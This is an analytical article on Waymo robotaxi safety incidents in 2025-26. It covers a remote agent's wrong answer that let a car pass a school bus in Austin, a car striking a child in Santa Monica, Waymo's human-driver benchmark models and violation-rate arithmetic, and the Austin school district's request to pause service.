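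Waymo told Markey that its agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle live ones. *Advice, not control* adds that Waymo tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition. These precautions are relevant to an agent who has to spot red lights on a bus. More useful evidence would be this agent's own certification and earlier answers to the same prompt, along with the error rate of other agents. If agents often got the answer wrong, it would make little sense to single out the agent in Novi.

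### A car that moved after a single answer

Carelessness by the agent would not explain why one word was enough for the car to proceed. Five weeks after the incident, and two weeks before the NTSB published its findings, Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its automated driving system (ADS) "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance and asked why the car had followed unsafe guidance.

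The question is fair, but the senator's staff went slightly too far in writing that the NTSB had found that the car relied on incorrect information. The NTSB reported that the agent answered and that the car "then resumed travel". That sequence doesn't quite prove that the car relied on the answer. Waymo told Markey that the ADS settles the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so the software could have reached the same wrong conclusion independently. The timing makes that unlikely, and the car's logs would show whether it did.

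Waymo's assurance may be accurate but not cover this kind of mistake. Its letter says that the ADS is designed to reject unsafe *path* suggestions, and gives the example of a car that delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the agent believes. In Austin, the agent gave the car false information about the bus, on a point that determined whether the car had to stay stopped. If the lane ahead was clear, a check for obstacles would have found no reason to wait.

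The most important evidence is therefore what the ADS had detected before and after the reply. If it had recognised the flashing lights or the stop arms with high confidence and then let a "No" override them, that would be a serious design flaw. If it had failed to recognise the signals and had stopped only as a precaution, the main weakness would be in detection, and Waymo would have been relying on one person to catch what the ADS missed. Footage from the bus's cameras cannot show which happened, because the car would look the same from outside in both cases.

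Investigators would also need to know the rules the software applies to an agent's answer. A more cautious design might keep the car stationary until the bus moved off, or send the question to a second agent if the first answer conflicted with the sensors. Either rule would cause delays and leave some cars stopped in the road unnecessarily, a problem Waymo has built features to reduce. The NTSB did not say whether the software had any such rule.

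On the public evidence, the most plausible explanation is a combination of the agent's error and the design. A correct answer would probably have kept the car in place, and a stricter design might have kept it there despite the wrong answer. Agents will sometimes be wrong however well Waymo trains them, and a company that sends them questions about school buses has to plan for that. How much weight to give the design depends on numbers that are not public, especially how often Waymo's cars send this prompt and how often the answer is wrong.

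Knowing exactly why the agent gave that answer might not help much to explain the other Austin incidents. The NTSB did not report that remote assistance was involved in any of them, and the cars that never slowed down for a bus were very unlikely to have been waiting for a reply from an agent.

### The records and Waymo's response

Much of the missing evidence should exist. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle and regularly audits the logs. As a party to the investigation, Waymo can supply the logs to the NTSB.

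NHTSA may have less of this information. In December, the agency asked Waymo when the ADS had requested remote help in each incident up to 3 December, which left out the 12 January incident. When it later questioned the company about the Santa Monica crash, it also asked for the location of any remote assistance and the delay involved. Those answers concern Santa Monica rather than Austin, and the spaces for them are blank in the released copy of Waymo's reply.

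In response to the NTSB's findings, a Waymo spokesperson told the Austin station KXAN, in remarks that School Bus Fleet reprinted, that the company appreciated the board's work and would remain a "committed and collaborative party" to the investigation. Waymo also said it was working with the school district on tests to better understand stop-arm lighting patterns and conditions. In those remarks, Waymo did not explain the agent's answer or why the car had moved.

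Waymo had said that its December session with the district's buses was for studying their lighting patterns. It was still studying them in March, which suggests that its engineers saw room to improve how the cars recognise the signals, as well as how agents answer questions about them.

### The incident of 14 January

Two days after the East Oltorf Street incident, another Waymo car passed an Austin ISD school bus. The NTSB gave only two details, that the bus was a 2023 International and that it was operating on a special-needs route. (International is the make of the bus. Reuters printed it with a small "i", which makes it sound like a bus from abroad.)

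The NTSB did not give the time or place, or say whether the car stopped first or contacted remote assistance. In its statement of the same day, the district still called the 12 January violation the most recent, so it probably did not yet know about the new one. It is unclear whether the district's total of 24 violations by mid-January includes the new one.

The two buses came from different manufacturers, so an oddity in one maker's lights is a little less likely to explain both incidents. The special-needs route could matter if boarding took longer than usual, for example because a student needed a wheelchair lift. A stopped car would then have had to wait longer. If this car also sent a prompt and received a wrong answer, the two incidents together would be much stronger evidence of a problem with the prompt or the images than the East Oltorf Street incident alone.

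## 23 January 2026: the child struck in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the East Oltorf Street incident, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. The crash did not involve a school bus, and the NTSB reported no contact with remote assistance before the impact. Neither the fault that led to Waymo's recall nor the agent's wrong answer in Austin helps explain the crash.

At about 8:30 a.m. that Friday, according to the NTSB, the car dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five southbound vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street.

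The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went to the front of the vehicle and quickly crossed the street through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Suburban, a very large SUV, stood between her and the car approaching from the south.

The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She had come from the left, so she had already crossed most of the car's width, and another step might have taken her clear. She fell, then walked to the east kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, where the agent in the Austin exchange also worked, called 911. The agent later gave the car directions to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived.

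The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. A neighbouring zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet to the south, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB did not say how fast the car was going in the 15 mph zone. It may already have been doing 17 mph there, or it may have kept to the limit and sped up afterwards, since gaining 2 mph in 30 feet takes only gentle acceleration. Speeding up after leaving the 15 mph zone would have been legal, but the car would have been accelerating past a queue of cars during school drop-off.

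The NTSB did not report the impact speed, when the ADS detected the girl, or when the car began to brake. The public figures on these points come from Waymo.

### The double-parked SUV

The first accounts described the scene differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's evaluation on 28 January, described the child running "from behind a double parked SUV towards the school". It also mentioned other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. News reports, including Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), repeated the detail about the SUV.

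Five weeks later, the NTSB described the Suburban SUV that hid the girl as part of a queue at a stop sign and did not mention double parking. The Suburban was apparently not double-parked, though other vehicles nearby may have been.

Waymo's descriptions were closer to the NTSB's. In the crash report it had to file, which NHTSA (2026) released, Waymo wrote that vehicles had stopped in the opposing lane to the car's left. Its public statement mentioned a "tall SUV". Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) misquoted that statement as including the words "double-parked SUV".

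The difference affects how much warning a driver had. A double-parked car is out of place, and outside a school it suggests that somebody is about to get out. Drivers pass queues at stop signs every day without expecting anyone to run out of them. The NTSB's version still makes the danger only a little less obvious, because parents stuck in a queue near a school at 8:30 in the morning do let their children out.

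Early reports also differed on the time of the crash and whether the girl was hurt. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* put the crash at 7:40 a.m. This is almost certainly wrong, because Waymo gave the time as 8:28 and, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), the police said officers responded at about 8:31. The police at first reported no injuries, but Waymo told NHTSA that the girl had minor injuries, and the NTSB later reported the same. The police said she had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty.

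### Waymo's model of a human driver

Waymo published *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened its evaluation. It said that its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to "under 6 mph" before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its system. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released video.

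The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo chose a standard that is demanding in one respect. *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), Waymo's paper, describes NIEON as a driver who never gets tired, drunk or distracted and always looks at the danger, and acknowledges that no such person exists.

A simulation with the model goes roughly like this:

1. The model human takes the place of the ADS, with the same position and speed that the Waymo car had when the conflict began.
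2. The human starts with an expectation, such as that the road ahead will stay clear. Analysts mark the moment when evidence against it first appears and the moment when that evidence becomes clear.
3. A statistical model, which Waymo fitted to real crashes and near-crashes, converts the interval into a response time. A sudden threat produces a fast response, and a slowly developing one produces a slower response.
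4. The human brakes, with or without a swerve. Braking builds up to 8.3 metres per second squared, about 0.85 times the acceleration of gravity (0.85 g), which takes 0.28 seconds.
5. The simulation shows whether the car still hits anything, and how fast.

Response time in this model depends on surprise, which is more realistic than using a fixed reaction time for every situation. But whoever runs the model has to decide what the driver expected and when the surprise began. For a child coming out from behind a Suburban, slightly different choices could change the result by several miles per hour. Waymo's statement did not include those choices or the resulting response time.

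*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the modeled human driver prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. All four researchers worked for Waymo. The difference of two collisions in 16 is small, but Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in every case. The method's peer review did not cover the Santa Monica calculation, which Waymo ran after the crash.

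The most important assumption is in the first step. In the version of the paper Waymo released in 2022, Scanlon and colleagues write that the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test. They distinguish conflict avoidance, which is what a driver does to keep a dangerous situation from developing, from collision avoidance, which is emergency braking or steering once one has developed. NIEON measures only collision avoidance. Their examples of conflict avoidance include keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions", which means allowing for what might be hidden from view.

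The hypothetical human driver who hits the girl at 14 mph therefore approaches the gap at 17 mph, because the Waymo car did. The comparison does not show how fast a human would have chosen to drive past that queue. A careful parent might have driven at 10 mph, and a driver late for work at 25 mph.

### What the braking figures imply

Waymo's figures are enough for a rough calculation of how much the approach speed mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever speed it started at. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 289 − 36 = 253 off the square. For another car that brakes equally hard over the same distance, with speeds in mph:

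impact speed² = approach speed² − 253

The impact speed falls to zero at an initial speed of √253, or about 15.9 mph, so a car going any slower would have stopped before it reached the girl.

If the Waymo car braked at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road, it would have slowed from 17 to 6 mph in 0.63 seconds, over 10.6 feet. At the same braking rate, a car that hit her at 14 mph would have covered the first 6.7 feet of that distance at a steady 17 mph, which takes 0.27 seconds, and braked for only the last 3.9 feet. Hitting her at 6 mph instead of 14 mph thus corresponds to braking about a quarter of a second earlier. If the Waymo car also braked harder than the model human, the difference in when they began braking was even smaller.

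The same arithmetic gives impact speeds for other approach speeds:

| Approach speed | Impact speed if the car brakes when the Waymo car did | Impact speed if it brakes 0.27 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | 2 mph |
| 10 mph | stops | stops |

At an approach speed of 17 mph, the faster reaction lowers the impact speed by 8 mph, a large benefit for a 9-year-old. But a driver with the slower reaction who approached at 10 mph would not have hit her at all, while one who approached at the speed limit would have hit her almost at full speed. Whether the Waymo car did worse or much better than a human therefore depends on which driver it is compared with.

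The table assumes that every car was at the same point on the road when the girl appeared, 10.6 feet from her path at the moment the Waymo car began to brake. A slower car would probably have been further back, with more room to stop, and a faster one might already have gone past. The calculation also ignores the time brakes take to build up force, and its inputs are approximate. If the car's real speed was half a mile per hour higher or lower, the threshold for stopping moves to 16.4 or 15.4 mph. A car at 15 mph still stops, but with only about a foot to spare, so the calculation doesn't prove that the lower limit would have prevented the collision.

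The point of impact offers a weak check on whether the car reacted as quickly as Waymo claimed. If the girl ran at 8 to 10 feet per second, and the side of the Suburban was about 9 feet from the line of the car's right headlight, she would have been in the open for roughly a second. The car braked for 0.63 seconds, which would leave a few tenths of a second for the ADS to detect her and apply the brakes, consistent with a prompt reaction. The estimate also implies that the modeled human driver responded in well under a second, so Waymo does not seem to have compared its car with a slow driver. However, her pace and the width of the gap are guesses, and the car's logs would be far better evidence.

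### Whether the car should have gone more slowly

NHTSA's evaluation, PE26001, is mainly about how the car drove before the collision. The agency wrote that it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to the school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were present. It expected to examine how Waymo intends the ADS to behave in and around school zones, including whether it obeys speed limits. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, the same number as the December recall.

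NHTSA asked the company more specific questions, which Waymo's redacted reply reproduces. The agency asked how Waymo identifies school zones and sets the speed limit for them, and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. It also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, and how many times it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The car in Santa Monica had let out a passenger in front of the school just before the crash, so the company can hardly argue that its software had no indication of the car's surroundings. The drop-off does not show whether the ADS then drove any differently on 24th Street.

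NHTSA also requested video from 30 seconds before contact, alongside a rendering of the car's speed, its planned path and the paths it predicted for other people. This material would show when the ADS first detected the girl, and probably also the left turn and the car's speed in the 15 mph zone.

A few days after the crash, Phil Koopman argued that the car should have approached more slowly. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he wrote that a child appearing between vehicles outside a school is an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". He thought the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver who slows down because of the visible risk, and that Waymo's NIEON model leaves out any caution due before the child came into view. He is right about that omission, and Waymo's own researchers had written much the same about the limits of their model.

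Some of Koopman's other claims are weaker. He contrasted the careful driver with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", and saw no reason to credit Waymo with more caution than it claimed. The NTSB later reported that the car was going 8 mph below the limit. This might have been caution, or the car might have been accelerating after its turn, since four queuing vehicles take up only about 100 feet. He also wrote that Waymo had come "so very close" to a fatal crash. An impact below 6 mph is hard to describe that way, although the outcome depended on about ten feet of braking.

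In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman contrasted quick reactions with good judgement, saying that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. A careful driver might also have avoided the school. This car could not really do so because it had a passenger to deliver there, but Waymo could decide not to serve school entrances at those hours. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, asked Waymo to release the video and show what the child had been doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since published a written description of her movements.

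Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The table above supports him. But he also said that Waymo had not been very open with its data in recent months. KQED reported that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

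At a Senate hearing on 4 February, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz raised the crash with Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, Peña replied that Waymo's analysis found the car had caused less harm than a human driver would have. That reply addresses how the car reacted, but not whether it should have approached more slowly. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have over the same mileage, but an average over millions of miles cannot show how a car should pass a queue outside a school.

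Waymo can reasonably defend the car's approach speed. The car was well below the limit, nobody has shown that the drivers around it were going any slower, and a system that crawled past every line of stopped vehicles would be a nuisance. Near a school at drop-off time, however, the nuisance is small, since covering 300 feet at 12 mph instead of 17 takes five seconds longer. If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted well, but going more slowly would still have been better. It is less certain that a careful driver would have gone slower than 17 mph. The speeds of other cars on 24th Street that morning would help answer that, and the school's surveillance camera may have recorded some of them.

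NHTSA would also have to decide how much caution is enough before it could call the car's behaviour a defect. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law centres on standards for vehicles, not drivers, which leaves state legislatures to regulate how computerised drivers behave in traffic. The December recall showed that a manufacturer can report bad driving as a safety defect. But passing a loading school bus is plainly illegal, whereas the law sets no numerical standard for appropriate caution where the limit is 25 mph.

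In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON that could be used to assess the car's approach. Waymo developed the new model, called ReD for "Reference Driver", with researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands. NIEON mainly models when a human reacts to a threat. ReD also simulates how a careful driver handles uncertainty about what others will do, and can model someone who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The announcement did not mention Santa Monica. Running ReD from the drop-off on Pearl Street and letting it set its own speed on 24th Street would be a much fairer test than the one behind the 14 mph figure, although outsiders would still need to check how Waymo set it up.

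PE26001 also covers what Waymo did after the impact. Because no one was on board to get out and look at the girl, it mattered what the remote agent could see, especially whether the agent knew where she was before the car moved again. The NTSB did not say how soon the agent called or how long the car waited in the lane.

### Reports that the NTSB had cleared the car

The NTSB's March report did not discuss recklessness. Newton's local news article, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, wrongly says that the report "concludes that a Waymo robotaxi did not behave recklessly".

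Newton also reported that the board had found that the ADS detected the child and braked hard, "significantly reducing its speed". The NTSB wrote only that the car braked. The rest resembles Waymo's January statement, so Newton presented a company's claim as a federal finding. The same goes for the remark that the system had "responded within its programmed capabilities" in a difficult case. The preliminary findings contain no such assessment, and investigators could hardly make one without deciding how the system should have approached the school.

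Newton's article erred in the other direction on speed. It stated that school zones have an automatic limit of 15 mph and that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash, then mentioned that the limit had risen to 25 mph about 40 feet earlier. The car may have been speeding in the 15 mph zone, but its speed of 17 mph after leaving the zone does not make that likely.

College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* had gone further a few weeks before the NTSB published the location, under the heading "The Waymo Was Speeding". The writer had visited the school and assumed that the crash happened in front of it on Pearl Street, where the limit is 15 mph when children are present. After readers pointed to 24th Street, the writer added a note that the change did not affect the analysis, but it does affect the claim of speeding, because the limit at the crash site was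 25 mph. The article also makes a better argument that does not depend on the limit, which is that cars should creep past the school at drop-off time because the stop signs are about 50 yards apart and there are parents and children everywhere.

The Santa Monica Daily Press got both points right in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. It gave the 17 mph speed and the two speed limits, kept the board's account separate from those of the police and Waymo, and reported that the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

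## Winter 2025-26: comparison with human drivers and the call to pause service

Waymo answered complaints about its cars that winter mainly by comparing them with human drivers. When it announced the school bus recall on 5 December, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than people at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios. On 23 January, the day the NTSB opened its Austin investigation, Waymo said it was confident that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Blad attributed the statement to Peña, who also said that Waymo's cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week across the country and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision.

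In between, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quoted a Waymo statement that its cars had "12x fewer" crashes that injured pedestrians and that the company was "invested in demonstrating" better performance around school buses than human drivers. Koopman pointed out that being invested in demonstrating something is different from having achieved it. He was right about that sentence, but Waymo claimed outright in December and again on 23 January that it had achieved this.

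### The pedestrian injury figure

The method behind the twelvefold figure is in Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's study of its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It works like this:

1. The researchers take the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA and count those in which a pedestrian was hurt, however slightly and whoever was at fault.
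2. They calculate a human crash rate from police reports and traffic mileage in the same counties. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and raise the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.
3. They multiply the human rate by Waymo's mileage, which gives the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

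Waymo counted 5 pedestrian injury crashes up to December 2025, compared with the 66 that human drivers would have had. That is 92% fewer, roughly the twelvefold difference in the statement. In Waymo's newest update, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, the count is 7 against an expected 93. The Santa Monica crash should be one of the 7, because Waymo reported a minor injury.

Seven is a small enough count that chance could have produced it from a true average between about 3 and 14. The real advantage could therefore be anywhere from sixfold to thirtyfold. Even sixfold would be impressive, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can check it.

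But the figure doesn't measure whether the cars obey school bus signals. A crash counts only if the Waymo car touched something and somebody was hurt. A car that illegally passes an extended stop arm without a collision adds miles but no crash, which very slightly improves the ratio. The figure also combines all of Waymo's software versions, the same weakness Koopman saw in the company's mileage totals. Waymo correctly says that dividing up the miles would weaken the statistics.

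The lack of collisions at school buses is weak evidence too. According to FOX 7 Austin, NHTSA counted 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or between three and four a year. School Bus Fleet reported that a 2025 survey by state directors of school transport estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes a year. That is one death per roughly 11 million passes. Injuries are more common than deaths, but a human driver who illegally passed two dozen buses would very probably not have hit anyone either.

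### Austin's violations

By mid-January, Austin ISD had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars. These were the 19 incidents in the district's November letter, one on 1 December, and four that FOX 7 Austin dated to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. (13 December was a Saturday, so either that bus was on a special trip or the date is wrong.) The total therefore excludes the 14 January incident that the NTSB mentioned, which would have been the 25th.

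The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) dated the latest violation to 19 January, when a car drove through the opposite lane as children waited to cross. This is almost certainly the 19 December incident, because Blad described that incident in nearly the same terms and 19 January was Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a school holiday.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Five of the 24 violations came after 17 November, when Waymo finished installing it. Excluding Thanksgiving and the winter break, that is about one per school week, down from one and a half before, but five violations are too few to tell whether the drop reflects a real improvement or chance.

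Human drivers committed nearly all of Austin's violations. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations and that Waymo's might seem "a small drop in the bucket". He took Waymo's seriously anyway because about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Koopman concluded from this that human drivers are "more trainable" than a Waymo robotaxi.

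The 98% figure is weak evidence that citations change drivers' behavior. If about 1% of local drivers receive a citation in a given period, about 99% of any randomly chosen group will not receive one, even if citations have no effect. The drivers with a first citation were, if anything, more likely than average to get another. The overall trend is better evidence that citations work. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it put cameras on its buses in 2024, and now has a little over 7,000. He credited a fall in repeat offenders. The two totals may have been counted differently, but a drop of roughly 30% to 40% is hard to dismiss.

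### Koopman's estimate and its denominators

Koopman tried to turn the totals into rates. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations came to about 12 per 100 cars. The area has about 700,000 residents and roughly two cars per household, so 7,000 violations came to roughly 1 per 100 human drivers. In a later article, Koopman described Waymo's record as "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers and called the analysis back-of-the-envelope.

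The comparison may favor Waymo in one respect, because its 24 violations happened in about five months, whereas Hafezizadeh's description suggests that the 7,000 cover a year. If so, only about 0.5% of human drivers received a violation in a comparable period, and the gap would be 24-fold.

Correcting for the bigger problem would favour Waymo, because a robotaxi works for most of the day while a private car is usually parked. If a robotaxi met twelve times as many stopped school buses as a private car, Koopman's original gap would disappear.

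Waymo's two updates show that its cars drove about 10.3 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026. If the fleet had 200 cars, each averaged about 285 miles a day, roughly eight or nine times as far as a private car driven 12,000 miles a year. If the fleet had grown by then, the multiple was smaller.

The robotaxis also drove many of those miles at night and at weekends, when few school buses are out, whereas commuters do much of their driving at the same times as the buses. The district's main bus hours total 8 hours and 10 minutes a day. A robotaxi that drove through all of them without a break would have twelve times the exposure of a private car that drove for 41 minutes of them, a fairly ordinary commute. Robotaxis have to charge and wait for passengers, so their actual multiple was probably lower.

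With these corrections, Waymo's cars were probably between about as bad as local drivers and four times worse, so Koopman's tenfold figure is likely too high. But Austin's numbers don't support Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers.

The right denominator is the number of times a vehicle met a stopped school bus with its signals on. Waymo has not published this number, although NHTSA asked for a similar figure in December. "Thousands" of encounters a week is too vague and may include buses that were moving or had their signals off.

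The comparison depends heavily on how many relevant encounters Waymo's cars had. If they had 3,000 a week nationally, Austin's share would be 300, because the city accounts for about a tenth of the fleet's miles. That would make 5,400 encounters over 18 school weeks, and 24 violations would be one in every 225. For human drivers, 7,000 violations a year across 519 buses and 180 school days is one per bus every 13 days. Human drivers would therefore have the better record if each bus met more than about 17 of them a day with its signals on. A bus on a street like East Oltorf could meet that many at one or two stops. If Waymo had 9,000 encounters a week, however, the threshold would rise to about 50 drivers a day, and it would be much less clear who had the better record.

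### One offender or two hundred

Koopman compared Waymo's cars with separate human drivers when he divided by 200. Elsewhere he treated the fleet as one driver, writing that a person who broke the school bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes.

A measure of risk has to count Waymo's fleet as many cars, not as a single driver. At Koopman's 1% rate, and with each robotaxi having ten times the exposure of a private car, a person who drove as much as 200 robotaxis would have had about 20 citations even if they drove as well as the average Austin resident. Waymo's 24 violations, the basis for calling it a repeat offender, are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous each trip was.

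Counting the fleet as one driver makes more sense when judging whether the offender learned anything. Citing one Austin resident doesn't correct the next, but Waymo can change every car's behaviour with one update, and it had received plenty of warnings by November. By this measure, the violations after the update are worse than they seem from their number alone, because the company had already tried to correct the behaviour in every car that committed them.

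The distinction would matter for Koopman's proposal that states use a points system to decide when to restrict a driverless fleet. Under a fixed limit on violations, a large fleet of excellent cars would eventually reach the limit, while a small fleet of bad ones might not. A workable system would have to adjust for exposure, which requires the encounter figures that Waymo has not published.

### The district's request and Waymo's refusal

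In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD formally demanded that Waymo stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., and confirm this by the end of the same day. The pause was to last until Waymo had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said Waymo had respectfully declined to pause service because it "did not agree with our risk assessment," according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Pickford gave the same reason in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Neither explained what Waymo disagreed with, and Waymo has not published its own assessment.

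The district kept asking Waymo to pause service. In a statement in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, Sneed said there had been "numerous requests" and described the video of 1 December, in which a bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it. Pickford told ABC News, in a report carried by Good Morning America, that Waymo's cars did not need to be on the district's roads until the company had fixed the problem. The district repeated its request on 14 January, and Blad reported that schools in Atlanta had made a similar one. At the Senate hearing on 4 February, Peña said Waymo was evaluating each incident and developing fixes, but did not commit to a pause, according to The Verge.

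### The case for a pause

Koopman based his argument on the operational design domain, the conditions that Waymo designed its cars for. He thought the early incidents should have shown Waymo that its cars could not handle stopped school buses. In his view, Waymo should then have excluded such buses from the domain until it had a working solution, and kept its cars away from them as far as possible. He held the cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, as he would again after the Santa Monica crash, and applied it to each situation separately. A good average in other situations was no excuse, he argued, just as a human driver could not contest a school bus citation by pointing to years without a crash.

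He also objected to Waymo making the decision. The company might like the odds, he wrote, but "it is not their gamble to make", since schoolchildren bore the risk. He later asked whether people outside the company should help decide when to suspend service. State regulators can sometimes suspend service themselves. Blad noted that California suspended the permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, in 2023 after finding that its cars could not safely operate without a human driver.

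Missy Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told The Verge that a pause was "not a heavy lift", because it would last only 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. The district had asked for a pause more than five times as long, which would include both rush hours. She argued more convincingly that Waymo would have avoided a large public investigation if it had chosen to stay out of school zones until it had a fix.

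A complete shutdown was not the only option. Besides the safety drivers he wanted near school buses, Koopman suggested several narrower ones:

- avoiding scheduled bus stops around the times when buses are due;
- using bus locations, which Austin ISD's tracking app has provided since 2016;
- treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights showed.

Some of these options would have been imperfect, because buses run late and a car that waits behind every parked school bus will sometimes wait a long time. But the third directly addresses the problem of recognising signals, and might have prevented the 12 January violation if remote workers could not override it.

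### The case against a pause

The best argument for Waymo's refusal is that people would still have needed to travel. Waymo's service in Austin runs through Uber, so many passengers would presumably have ridden with a human driver instead, and Waymo's figures suggest that human drivers injure more people. A reader commenting on Koopman's second article made a general version of this argument, asking whether it was worth accepting worse performance in a few rare cases in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries overall.

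According to Waymo's data, its cars drove about 57,000 miles a day in Austin in the first half of 2026. If a third of that fell within the district's hours, a pause over a semester of 90 school days would have removed about 1.7 million miles. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, against 3.25 for human drivers. If humans had driven all those miles instead, there would have been roughly four to five more injury crashes, most of them probably minor. At the national ratio of deaths to illegal passes, preventing a semester's worth of Waymo violations would have saved far less than one life.

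This calculation probably overstates the harm a pause would do. Some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or travelled later. The human average includes drunk and late-night drivers, who are less common at 8 a.m. on a school day. The national ratio is also based on human drivers, who may slow down or look for children as they pass a bus. Software that fails to recognise the signals could be more or less dangerous. Even so, the estimate makes Waymo's rejection of an eight-hour daily shutdown easier to defend than its critics allowed. The district's condition was also very demanding, since no operator can guarantee that its drivers will never break a traffic law.

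The estimate gives Waymo little reason to reject measures short of a full pause. Routing cars around bus stops or making them wait for every stopped school bus would have kept nearly all of the trips, along with whatever safety benefit they bring. Koopman wrote that, as far as was known, Waymo had not adopted such measures.

### Two later recalls

In the spring of 2026, Waymo restricted its cars while it worked on other faults. The first recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict service at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Waymo had also stopped service in San Antonio while it reviewed its flood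 procedures. The final remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), although Electrek described the recall as an ordinary over-the-air software fix.

The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after making operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began to resume it on 25 June, after starting to install new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

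| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known events before the recall decision | at least 20 in Austin | 1 described | at least 13 |
| Restriction on service | none reported | same day | after the April events, and again from 19 May |
| Recall decision | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
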